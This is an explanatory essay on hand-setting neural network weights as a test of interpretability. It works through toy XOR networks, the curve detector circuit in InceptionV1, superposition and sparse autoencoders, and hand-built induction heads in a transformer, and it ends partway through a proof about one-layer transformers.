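# Hand-writing a neural network's weights as a test of whether it is understood

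## What the test asks and what it could show

Hand-writing a neural network means choosing its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, by reasoning about what each one should do. Normally an optimiser finds the weights from data, and even the network's makers cannot explain its inner workings in much detail. Some researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work, treat hand-writing as a test of explanation. They hold that someone who understands part of a network should be able to set that part's weights without copying the originals and get the same behaviour.

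The test is appealing partly because a verbal explanation of a network is easy to produce and hard to check, whereas hand-written weights can be run to see what answers they give. But a hand-written network may reach the right answers by a different method from the trained one, in which case the explanation behind it is wrong about the trained network. Much of the argument over the test is about how to tell when this has happened.

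### Neurons, layers and transformers

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It takes a list of numbers x, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a further number b (the bias), and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. In symbols, the output is ReLU(w·x + b), where w·x is the sum of the products and ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", replaces negative numbers with zero. If a neuron has two inputs that are each 0 or 1, weights of 1 and 1, and a bias of −1, it outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. This neuron is a tiny hand-written network that computes logical AND.

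Neurons come in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Training starts from random weights. A loss function scores how wrong the network's outputs are on a batch of examples, and the optimiser adjusts every weight and bias slightly to lower that score. Training repeats this step many thousands of times. Networks for images mostly use convolution, which applies one small grid of weights at every position in the image, so it can detect the same feature anywhere.

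Language models use a different design, the transformer. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) developed much of the vocabulary that researchers now use to analyze transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result to it, so every later layer can use what earlier layers added.

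Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called a query, a key and a value. To update a position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key at every position up to and including its own. It converts these scores into proportions that sum to 1, mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the mixture by a fourth matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The queries and keys therefore determine where the head copies information from, and the values determine what it copies. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It passes the position's vector through a row of neurons like the ones above, often with a smoother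 function in place of ReLU, and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token.

Writing a transformer by hand means filling in all of these matrices. In a large language model they hold billions of numbers.

### Features, circuits and the seventh argument

The test in its present form comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay about InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed studying such networks a few neurons at a time, in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that a neuron or a direction in activation space represents. Activation space has one axis for each neuron in a layer, so a direction in it is a weighted combination of neurons. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. One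 circuit in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a window feature at the top of its field of view with a wheel feature at the bottom.

Olah and colleagues described a family of neurons that they called curve detectors, and gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. They were responding to some researchers who thought that image networks respond mainly to texture, and that neurons which seem to track a meaningful property are misleading.

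The first four arguments concern what makes the neurons respond. An image optimised to excite one of them is full of curves. The photographs that excite it most contain curves at the expected angle, and so do the computer-drawn test images that excite it. If a researcher rotates one of those photographs, the neuron gradually stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts to respond. The fifth and sixth arguments concern the circuit. The weights leading into the neuron can be read as a procedure for detecting curves, and the later neurons that use its output detect curved shapes such as circles and spirals.

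In the last item, "Handwritten Circuits", Olah and colleagues write that they understand the detectors well enough to do "a cleanroom reimplementation, hand setting all weights to reimplement curve detection". The phrase comes from software, where a clean-room team rebuilds a program from a description of what it does, without seeing the original code. They report that the new weights "significantly mimic the original curve detectors". A follow-up, *Curve Circuits* (2021), compares the two sets of neurons across a range of radii and orientations and finds that the artificial ones approximate the natural ones.

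Unlike the fifth argument, which relies on reading the weights, the seventh tests whether the explanation leaves out weights that matter. Olah and colleagues admit that the circuit contains many smaller weights whose role they do not understand. Somebody who only reads the weights has to decide which ones matter and may ignore those that do not fit. A hand-written version contains only what the explanation mentions. If it behaves like the original, the unexplained weights had little effect on the inputs tested. If it performs worse, the difference gives some idea of how much the explanation left out. The restriction to tested inputs matters because, as the essay acknowledges, even all seven arguments together cannot rule out that some rare stimulus other than a curve also activates these neurons.

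The essay proposes a similar test that takes less work. Someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when they edit its weights. For small enough circuits, these predictions can be proved mathematically, but a proof about a dozen neurons is a very small part of an account of the whole network.

The car circuit also shows why rewriting can be hard. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. It works because cars and dogs seldom appear together, and because a space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles. Some neurons therefore have several unrelated meanings. One in InceptionV1 responds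 to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 relations between features. A person writing weights by hand would naturally give each feature its own neuron, and the resulting network would be organised quite differently from the trained one.

### Making and knowing

The idea behind the test is much older than neural networks. The physicist Richard Feynman wrote "What I cannot create, I do not understand" on a blackboard at Caltech, where it remained when he died in 1988. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* describes the line as a favourite of synthetic biologists. Those at the J. Craig Venter Institute wrote a variant into the DNA of the first synthetic bacterial cell. Starting from that watermark, the historian Maurizio Esposito traced the idea back through Francis Bacon to antiquity.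 His *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition* gives a central place in this history to Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples.

Vico held in 1710 that the true and the made are convertible, so that to know a thing is to know how it comes to be. According to Daboin's *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, Vico ranked mathematics highest among the human sciences because the mind makes its own points and units, and physics lower because people did not make nature. On this view, a physicist can still prove an idea by producing something similar to nature in an experiment. Vico also used the principle against Descartes, arguing that because the mind does not make itself, it does not know how it makes itself (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Giambattista Vico*, 2003).

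A trained network does not fit neatly into this scheme, because people make the architecture and the training program but not the weights. A hand-written counterpart is closest to an experiment in physics as Vico understood it, since both produce something similar to the thing under study. The similarity may be deep or shallow.

The philosopher Fred Dretske defends a weaker form of the principle in *If You Can't Make One, You Don't Know How It Works* (2000). He argues that being able to make a thing is necessary for knowing how it works, but not sufficient. His son once built a television from a kit by following the manual, and learned nothing about how television works. The claim that being able to make a thing is necessary also needs qualifying, because a person can understand a device but lack the money or materials to build it. For neural networks the usual obstacle is labour, so a researcher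 who cannot fill in ten million weights may still understand what they do.

Dretske also has a reason for the rule against copying. *Robot Intentionality III*, course notes from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, quotes at length the essay in which he remarks that no recipe for cake can list a cake among its ingredients. A "hand-written" circuit that borrows trained weights for its difficult part breaks this rule, because it includes part of what it is supposed to explain. *A defence of constructionism*, a more recent statement of the maker's view, adds that the builder must also be able to place the thing in the network of relations that account for it. For a hand-written network, that means knowing how it relates to the trained one.

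### Three claims and the evidence for them

A working hand-written network can support three claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that the architecture, meaning the arrangement of layers and neurons, can compute the function. One working set of weights proves this without reference to any trained network. The second claim is behavioural match, which means that the hand-written network gives the same outputs as a particular trained one. The strongest is mechanistic match, which means that both networks compute those outputs by the same intermediate steps. Anyone who offers a hand-written circuit as evidence about how a trained network works needs this last claim.

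Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make nearly the same distinction between the second and third claims. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. It has explanatory faithfulness, over some range of data, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts at each layer closely match the model's activations there. They connect this to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing any information-processing machine: the goal of the computation, the algorithm, and the physical implementation. In a neural network, the lowest level is matrix multiplication, which is fully known. The open question is the algorithm, which can differ between two networks with the same goal.

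The evidence varies in strength. The most common kind is that the hand-written and trained networks' outputs agree on chosen inputs, and how much this shows depends on who chose the inputs and how. For example, an author who tests a curve detector only on clean drawings of curves will not learn how it responds to fur.

Agreement on all inputs is better, and it can sometimes be checked. A network that adds two three-digit numbers has a million possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Images have far too many. Even at 28 by 28 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10^1,888 possible images, so only a mathematical proof can cover every case.

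In the splice-in test, a researcher replaces part of a trained network with a hand-written version and measures how well the whole network still performs. The test is useful because the rest of the network supplies the inputs, including messy ones, and errors count only as far as they affect the final result. It needs a baseline, because if the network does nearly as well with the part deleted, a successful splice is only weak evidence that the part is understood.

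Agreement between the two networks' inner activations is the most direct evidence that they share a mechanism, but it also takes the most interpretation, because corresponding neurons can carry different numbers. Reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output, and neither does doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. The comparison has to allow for such differences without being so loose that any two networks match. A neuron can also carry a value that no later layer uses, so the best version of the comparison also changes the corresponding activation in both networks and checks that the outputs change together.

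Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that an explanation holds at some scale of precision, under some measure of precision, and that the right scale and measure depend on the explanation's purpose. Someone who wants guarantees about a safety-critical system needs a closer match between explanation and model than someone who wants to steer a model roughly.

### Two networks for one function

The function XOR, or "exclusive or", is a very small case that separates all of these. It takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1 and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single ReLU neuron cannot compute XOR. To return 0 on (0, 0), the neuron needs a bias b of zero or less, and to return 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs both weights to equal 1 − b. On (1, 1) it then outputs 2 − b, which is at least 2, but the correct output is 0.

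Two neurons in a hidden layer are enough, and there is more than one way to use them:

- Counting network: ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- Comparing network: ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1)

The counting network adds up the inputs and subtracts a penalty once the total exceeds 1. The comparing network measures how far apart the inputs are.

| Input | Counting: hidden neurons | Counting: output | Comparing: hidden neurons | Comparing: output |
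|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Either formula proves the weakest claim, that two hidden neurons suffice for XOR. Suppose the comparing network is the trained one, and a researcher who has not worked out its mechanism writes the counting network as an explanation. The two networks match perfectly on all four possible inputs, but the explanation is wrong because their hidden layers represent those inputs differently. The counting network's hidden layer keeps only the total, so it does not distinguish (1, 0) from (0, 1). The comparing network's hidden layer does distinguish those two, but it does not distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 1).

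Inputs from outside the task reveal the difference, provided that the researcher picks the right ones. At (0.5, 0.5), one network outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. But the two networks agree along all four edges of the square whose corners are the XOR inputs, so a researcher who held one input at 0 and varied the other from 0 to 1 would find no difference, however many points they tested. Inside the square, their outputs differ by twice the distance to the nearest edge.

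Editing the weights also shows that the counting explanation is wrong for the comparing network. If the explanation were right, deleting the second hidden neuron would raise the output on (1, 1) from 0 to 2. Instead, the output on (1, 1) stays at 0, and the output on (0, 1) drops from 1 to 0.

The result of the splice-in test depends on how much of the network the researcher replaces. Connecting the comparing network's hidden layer to the counting network's output weights, 1 and −2, makes the output for (0, 1) −2 instead of 1. But if XOR is one component of a larger network and receives only 0s and 1s from the other components, the researcher can replace the whole counting network with the whole comparing network without changing anything downstream.

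Even agreement on every input would not show that two networks use the same mechanism. The formula 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2) gives the same output as the comparing network for every pair of non-negative inputs, including fractions, but its three hidden neurons compute different things from the comparing network's neurons. Researchers have shown that several mechanisms can also fit the same trained network, so the problem is not limited to toy examples.

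### The objection that understanding lies in the training

Another criticism is that the weights are the wrong thing to try to understand. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. People understand those lines and teach them to students. After training, the same network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog. In their view, what people currently understand is the architecture, the loss function and the learning rule.

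Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compression, assuming that people can only understand what has a compact description. Noughts and crosses has one, since three rules are enough never to lose, although 255,168 different games are possible. Nobody has found anything similar for Go, where any handful of rules leaves out a lot of information about how to play better. Recognising objects is even harder to describe compactly, because most of the necessary information comes from the world, and much of the world is arbitrary detail. For example, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns tend to hold them. Such facts can't be derived from a general principle, so a network that uses them has to store them. Lillicrap and Kording cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. These attempts had not got much below 100,000 free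 parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken networks.

They also make a practical argument. A finished network's weights are useful for the one task it already performs. Someone who knows the architecture, loss function and learning rule can change these to produce networks for other tasks.

The usual reply is that training lets people build a network without knowing why any weight in it has the value it has. Training code is like Dretske's television kit, which someone can assemble into a working set by following the instructions, without knowing how the set works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." The two XOR networks have the same architecture of two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output, and both have zero error on the four training examples, so nobody can tell from the architecture and loss function which of the two a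 training run will produce. Adding the learning rule and the random starting weights does fix the outcome, but in practice the way to learn it is to run the training and look at the weights. Predicting what a network will do at (0.5, 0.5), or after an edit, requires a description of the network itself.

Lillicrap and Kording accept more of the hand-writing test than their conclusion suggests. They allow that researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, and they say a useful one would let people write code that constructs powerful networks directly, with no learning procedure. This criterion is the hand-writing test applied to whole networks. They doubt whether anybody can pass it for a task like image recognition.

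*Reading Made-Up Minds*, an essay on what researchers have found inside language models, separates two claims that people in this debate often conflate: that nobody can write a network's weights, and that nobody can understand them. Engineers recover the logic of compiled software without its source code, and researchers have recovered pieces of trained networks in a similar way. The distinction is sound, and it is a reason not to treat the test as a strict requirement for understanding. But the essay also says that no one can write the weights by hand, which is too sweeping, as the curve detectors showed.

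The compression argument is harder to answer. If Lillicrap and Kording are right, hand-writing should succeed where a short rule describes the task, as with curves or arithmetic, and do worse than training where performance depends on many details of the world. They gave handwritten digits as a case where even simple networks are hard to compress into a form people can read. The one direct attempt so far fits their prediction. The digit classifier that a language model wrote for *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) does far better than chance but far worse than a trained network of the same shape.

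## Curve detectors in an image classifier

InceptionV1 sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet. It has roughly 10,000 neurons, counting each convolutional neuron once rather than once per image position, and 1,056 of them are in the first five layers. The curve detectors are ten neurons in the fifth layer, mixed3b. Nobody labelled curves in the training data, so the detectors formed as a by-product of training the network to name objects. Olah and colleagues found similar neurons in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet.

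Nick Cammarata, lead author of *Curve Circuits*, and several colleagues at OpenAI first thought they could understand this family of neurons in a week, but it took them months. They spent much of that time measuring what the neurons respond to. Without those measurements, they would have had nothing to compare a hand-written version with.

### Ten neurons in mixed3b

The ten neurons respond to curves at different orientations, with a radius of around 60 pixels. The team studied neuron 379 most closely. It outputs a value above zero at about 11% of positions in ImageNet photographs. Its value before the ReLU averages about −200, so at most positions it is far from activating.

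Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by eye into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing the wrong way and images with no curve, without seeing how strongly neuron 379 had responded to each. The patches that had excited the neuron strongly were curves. Weak responses were harder to interpret and are far more common, so a simple count of patches makes the neuron look like a poor curve detector. When the team weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. The true share is probably higher, because when the team traced which inputs had excited the neuron, they found faint curves in some patches where Cammarata had seen none.

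The team also drew curves by computer, which, unlike curves in photographs, have a known radius and orientation. The best of these drawings raised the neurons' activation up to 24 standard deviations above average. The neurons were selective about orientation but responded to a wide range of radii, and even a straight edge, which is a curve of infinite radius, produced a partial response. A sharp corner activated them when one of its sides lined up with part of the right curve, and rounding off the corner increased the response. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. But the neurons were fragile, since a change in orientation or curvature too small for a person to notice could move their activation by several standard deviations.

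The neurons respond a little more when short lines stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The team called this combing. It appears in many image networks, and nobody is sure why. The short lines may be useful evidence of a real curve, since wheels have spokes and clock faces have marks around the rim. Responding to them may also help the network detect fur. Or combing may be a side effect of how the network builds its line detectors and have no use.

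### From edges to curves

The algorithm that the team read from the trained weights starts with Gabor filters, neurons whose weights form a small patch of alternating positive and negative stripes. A Gabor filter gives a high output when light and dark areas of the image line up with its stripes, as they do at an edge with the right position and angle. Most of these filters come in pairs with opposite signs, so one responds where the image goes from light to dark and the other where it goes from dark to light.

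The second layer adds the two outputs of such a pair. If one filter computes a total g, its partner computes −g, and the sum is ReLU(g) + ReLU(−g) = |g|, which is large at an edge whichever side is lighter. This is the same as the comparing network for XOR, with g in place of x1 − x2. The real neurons also add the outputs of filters at slightly different angles and positions, which makes them less sensitive to exactly where the edge is.

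The third layer joins neighbouring edges into short stretches of line, or proto-lines. The fourth layer, mixed3a, combines these into longer lines and early curves, and mixed3b combines those into the final curve detectors. In each of these later steps, an earlier shape gets a positive weight wherever it would lie along the tangent of the shape being built, which is the direction that shape runs at that point.

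Consider a detector for an arch, like the symbol ∩. From left to right, the arch climbs, levels off at the top and then descends. The detector therefore needs positive weights from climbing-line neurons on the left of its grid, from level-line neurons at the top and from descending-line neurons on the right. Its total before the ReLU is

b + Σₖ Σₚ Wₖ(p) · aₖ(p)

where b is the bias, aₖ(p) is the activation of earlier neuron k at grid position p, and Wₖ(p) is the weight from that neuron at that position. Each earlier neuron has its own grid of weights Wₖ, and the tangent rule gives the sign of the important entries.

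Line detectors alone cannot distinguish a cap, ∩, from a cup, ∪, because both are level in the middle. Early curve detectors supply the missing information. Olah and colleagues plotted the five-by-five grid of weights from an early curve detector to a full one in mixed3b with the same orientation. The positive weights traced out the curve, with small negative weights or zeros around it. Early curve detectors facing the opposite way have negative weights along the same path. These negative weights probably explain why the detectors in mixed3b do not respond to curves rotated by 180 degrees, whereas the early detectors in mixed3a respond weakly to them.

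The grids in these plots are slightly idealised. The network uses one set of weights to reduce the earlier activations to a smaller set of channels, applies a ReLU, and then applies the five-by-five weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and ignored the ReLU. They also noted many weaker connections from other kinds of neurons, which the algorithm leaves out.

### Rotated copies of one pattern

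The ten curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of each other, so explaining one is nearly enough to explain them all. *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes this property using a term from group theory, equivariance. A function f is equivariant if f(g·x) = g·f(x) for every transformation g in some set. Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten detectors' activations at one position, and g is a rotation by a multiple of 36 degrees. Rotating the image by 36 degrees should therefore move each activation one place along the list.

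The weights have the same symmetry. Suppose that ten early curve detectors, evenly spaced in orientation, feed ten full ones through 100 grids of weights, or 2,500 weights in total. If the pattern in each grid depends only on the angle between the two detectors, apart from an overall rotation, there are ten patterns to explain. The pattern for 36 degrees clockwise is the mirror image of the pattern for 36 degrees anticlockwise, and the other angles except 0 and 180 degrees pair up similarly, which leaves six patterns. Anyone who understands one grid of each pattern can produce the other 94 by rotating and reflecting those six.

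Similar reductions occur at other steps of the circuit. In the 2021 interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (80,000 Hours), Olah estimated that symmetry made the curve circuit about 50 times simpler. The circuit has around 50,000 parameters (weights and biases), so this would leave about a thousand numbers to account for.

The copies are not exact, although that factor assumes they are. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues compare the situation to a program with the same function pasted in many places, which a reader needs to understand only once. They also warn that a neuron may be wired slightly differently from the others in its family, or have some small exception, and that an explanation which treats the family as identical will miss this. Some families are missing a member. Finding the families also requires going through the neurons one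 at a time.

They also tested the idea independently. They trained a new network, loosely modelled on InceptionV1, whose architecture forced half of the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They did not tune it and its accuracy was very poor, but its version of mixed3b contained a family of curve detectors much like the original one. There would have been no reason to expect this if the ten neurons in InceptionV1 had only happened to look alike.

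### Writing the weights

Olah made the first version of the hand-written network, and Cammarata extended it for *Curve Circuits*, which calls it an "artificial artificial neural network". They started from a network with every weight set to zero. According to the slides for Olah's 2020 conference talk, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program then filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to the curve detectors. The program's author set the weights without looking at the original network.

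The program is too short to store 50,000 individually chosen weights, so nearly all of them must follow from a few rules about shapes, tangents and rotations. Lillicrap and Kording had argued that people can understand only what has a compact description, and they doubted that image recognition has one. The curve circuit does have one, at least for the part of its behaviour that the program reproduces. But the circuit is an early and unusually regular part of the network, so this result is little evidence about whether a dog detector could be compressed in the same way.

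"Clean-room" is also a generous description, because Olah, who wrote the replacement, was the researcher who first worked out how curve neurons are built from lines and edges. He did not copy the weights, but he had spent a long time looking at them and may have known things about them that the written explanation left out. A stricter experiment would give the published account to someone who had never looked inside InceptionV1.

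The hand-written neurons respond to drawn curves approximately as the originals do. This match on one kind of input proves that the algorithm in the explanation can detect curves, but it doesn't by itself show that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm. A network with a large arc-shaped stencil for every radius and orientation might do just as well on the same drawings without detecting lines as an intermediate step.

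The case for a mechanistic match therefore depends on the other evidence. The trained weights follow the tangent rule, and the team had separately studied the intermediate neurons and found that they respond to lines and early curves. This makes the case much stronger than in the XOR example, where a researcher guessed the mechanism from the outputs. Writing the weights by hand also shows that the steps the team had identified are enough to produce curve detection when combined, which is not obvious from plots of the weights.

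Combing could provide a sharper comparison between the hand-written detectors and the originals. If it is a side effect of how the network builds lines, a hand-written network that builds them the same way should show combing too, even though nobody designed it to. If the hand-written detectors did not respond to the perpendicular lines, the explanation would be missing something about either what the original neurons are for or how they are built.

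### Colour, texture and the rest of the network

The one known weakness of the hand-written detectors is that, unlike the originals, they do not cope with variations in colour and texture. This weakness would show up in tests on photographs, but it does not show up in tests on curves drawn on a plain background.

The trained weights give some idea of what is missing. In the equivariance article, Olah and colleagues trace connections from colour-contrast neurons, which detect one hue next to its opposite, to line detectors. A horizontal line detector receives positive weights from contrasts between the areas above and below the line, whatever the hues, and negative weights from contrasts between left and right. These connections help it respond to a boundary between two colours. Texture is a separate problem because a patch of stripes contains many lines but no outline. The trained network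 seems to deal with this partly through weak negative weights from parallel lines on either side of the curve, which make the curve detector respond more to a single line than to a repeating pattern.

Some of the small weights that the team could not explain may have a similar function. Such weights can be useless on a clean drawing but still matter in a photograph of a striped cushion, so the good match on drawings is only weak evidence that the unexplained weights are unimportant.

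Splicing the hand-written curve detectors into InceptionV1 and testing it on real photographs would show how much the missing colour and texture handling matters to the network. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Olah said that researchers could put a rewritten part into the original network in place of the part they had understood. He gave no figure for how accurately the network then classifies images, so his remark doesn't establish whether the omission reduces accuracy a little or a lot.

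Such a figure would also need careful interpretation, because replacing only ten of roughly 10,000 neurons might barely change overall accuracy even if the replacements were bad. It would have to be compared with the accuracy after simply deleting the ten neurons. Looking at the circle and spiral detectors in the next layers, which depend on curves directly, might be more informative. Olah's talk includes a similarly targeted experiment on a different circuit. When the team removed a neuron that detects a dog's head and neck facing right, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. Unlike a comparison of activations on drawn curves, that result links an explanation to the network's final answers.

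Interpretability researchers later listed several extensions of the curve work as open problems. One was to add colour to the hand-written detectors and measure how much of the original performance they recovered. Another was to apply causal scrubbing to the curve algorithm. In causal scrubbing, a researcher swaps in activations from other images wherever an explanation of the network implies that the swap should make no difference, then checks whether the network still behaves as before. This is awkward with photographs because it is hard to find two that share a curve at a given position and differ in everything else.

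Even with these gaps, 50,000 parameters is a lot to rebuild from an explanation. In 2021 Olah thought this was probably the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of parameters, millions of times as many.

### Curve features between the neurons

The original work took individual neurons as its units. This left unexplained why the ten neurons in the curve family cover orientations unevenly, with two wide gaps and some smaller ones. The team suggested that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, helped to fill the gaps.

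Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, went back to the same layer with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the activations of a layer as a combination of directions, with only a few directions in use at a time. In symbols, it approximates the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

where each dᵢ is a direction in activation space, fᵢ(x) is how strongly that feature is present, and b is a constant vector. Training penalises the autoencoder for large values of fᵢ(x), which pushes most of them to zero. There can be many more directions than neurons, so the method can pick out features that share neurons in superposition. Gorton trained the autoencoders on 5 billion activation vectors from ImageNet photographs, and for mixed3b used only the branch of the layer that contains the curve detectors.

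Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at several of the orientations that no single neuron covered. Gorton tested the features with the same kind of drawn curves the earlier team had used, so the two sets of measurements are directly comparable.

Gorton also decomposed one of the double-curve neurons, number 359. It split mainly into two features that each respond to a curve at one orientation, plus a third that responds to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artifact of the autoencoder rather than a real feature of the network. Retraining the autoencoder with a stronger penalty supported this suspicion, as the third feature became weaker and the other two became stronger. The paper is an early report that gives examples and does not measure how common such cases are.

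These results support the old account of the ten neurons, since the autoencoder found features like them without being designed to look for curves. But they also show that the account was incomplete. The hand-written network could not have revealed this, because a network written to imitate ten neurons can match all ten perfectly and still lack the curve features that lie between them. Splicing might run into a related problem. If a curve neuron also contributes a little to other features in superposition, a replacement that reproduces only its main response could disturb them.

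In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah still cited the rewriting of the curve circuit as a sign of how well such neurons stand up to investigation, but described superposition as the main challenge for the field. Olah argued that until researchers know how a network packs its features together, they cannot really tell what its weights are doing, and unexpected behaviour remains possible. Olah also said that transformers have much more superposition than image networks.

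## Induction heads in a language model

An induction head is an attention head in a transformer that continues patterns from earlier in the text. If "Dursley" follows "Mrs" once, the head raises the score of "Dursley" the next time "Mrs" appears. In general, after text of the form A B … A, it raises the score of B. This works even for random tokens that never occurred together in training, so the head cannot depend on a stored table of word pairs.

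Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in 2021, in transformers with two attention layers and no MLP layers. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) argued that these heads may account for most in-context learning, which is the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer.

The circuit needs two heads in different layers. A previous-token head copies each token's predecessor into a separate part of the residual stream. The induction head then attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current token, and copies the token at those positions. This rule is short enough to write into weights in full.

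### Weights for a five-token sequence

In the sequence "start A B C A", "start" is a special token that many models place before the text, and the right prediction for the next token is B. The residual stream in this example has 13 dimensions: four for the token, five for the position, and four that begin at zero and will hold a copy of the previous token. The token and position blocks are one-hot, with one entry set to 1 and the rest to 0. B at position 3 therefore starts as (0,0,1,0 | 0,0,1,0,0 | 0,0,0,0).

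In the table, the three entries in each bracket are the blocks of the matrix that act on the token, position and predecessor parts of the stream. In the output matrices, the blocks write to those parts instead. I is the identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged. S has ones just above its diagonal, so it turns position i into position i − 1 and position 1 into zeros. s is the score for a match.

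| Matrix | Previous-token head | Induction head |
|---|---|---|
| Query | [0, 100·S, 0] | [s·I, 0, 0] |
| Key | [0, I, 0] | [0, 0, I] |
| Value | [I, 0, 0] | [I, 0, 0] |
| Output | [0, 0, I] | [10·I, 0, 0] |

Only 33 of the 442 entries in these eight matrices are nonzero. After the second layer, the token block serves directly as the scores for the next token.

At position 3, the previous-token head's query is 100 in the place for position 2. It scores 100 against the key at position 2 and 0 against the others, so practically all the attention goes there, and the head writes A into B's predecessor block. The same happens at every later position. At position 5 the induction head's query is then s in the place for A, and only B has A as its predecessor:

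| Position | Token | Copied predecessor | Score | Attention if s = 1 | Attention if s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.149 | 0.00005 |
| 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.149 | 0.00005 |
| 3 | B | A | s | 0.405 | 0.9998 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.149 | 0.00005 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.149 | 0.00005 |

B's share is eˢ/(eˢ + 4), because the four other positions each contribute e⁰ = 1. The output matrix adds ten times the resulting mixture to the token block, which still holds a 1 for the current token, A. With s = 10, B scores 9.998 and A scores 1.001. With s = 1, B's score is only slightly higher than A's, at 4.05 compared with 3.98.

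Longer texts need higher match scores, since every extra position takes a little attention. In a text of 2,048 tokens with one match, a score of 10 gives B only 0.915. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand constructions for transformers, the error is at most a quarter if the matching position outscores all others by log(8N), where N is the maximum length. A later layer can then round the error away. For 2,048 tokens, that gap is 9.7. The position block also grows with the text, but the numbers j and j² can replace it, because 2(i − 1)j − j² is largest at j = i − 1.

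### The start token

The first position can attend only to itself, so the previous-token head records the first token as its own predecessor. This does no harm in the example because "start" never appears again. Without the start token, the sequence is "A B C A", and the first A records A as its predecessor. The induction head at the final A then finds two matches, B and the first A, and splits its attention between them. The token block already holds a 1 for A, so the network wrongly predicts A over B, by 6 to 5.

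A hand-written network without a start token needs another way to handle the first position, which has no previous token. The previous-token step in the *Cookbook* returns zeros there. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the first position a large negative score in the second layer, so the induction head ignores it.

The start token is also useful when there is nothing to copy. At the first C in the example, no earlier position matches, so the induction head spreads its attention evenly and copies a meaningless mixture. Elhage and colleagues found that trained induction heads then attend to the start token and do nothing. The hand-written head can do the same if the start token scores 5 against every query and has a value of zero. The start token then takes 98% of the attention when nothing matches, and B still gets 99.3% when it matches.

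### Why one layer is not enough

In a one-layer transformer, a head scores a position using only the current token, the token at that position, and where the two are. No earlier head has run, so B's vector contains nothing about the A before it. To test whether this explains why one-layer transformers lack in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each key could mix a position's own key with the preceding one. One-layer transformers then developed the in-context learning they had lacked.

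Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. Suppose Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants one of them but Alice doesn't know which. If only Alice can send a message, it must contain at least k bits, since Bob might want any of them. The proof builds a sequence in which each of Alice's bits follows a marker chosen by Bob. The marker is a question mark before the bit he wants and 0 before the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so an induction head at the end should output the bit Bob wants.

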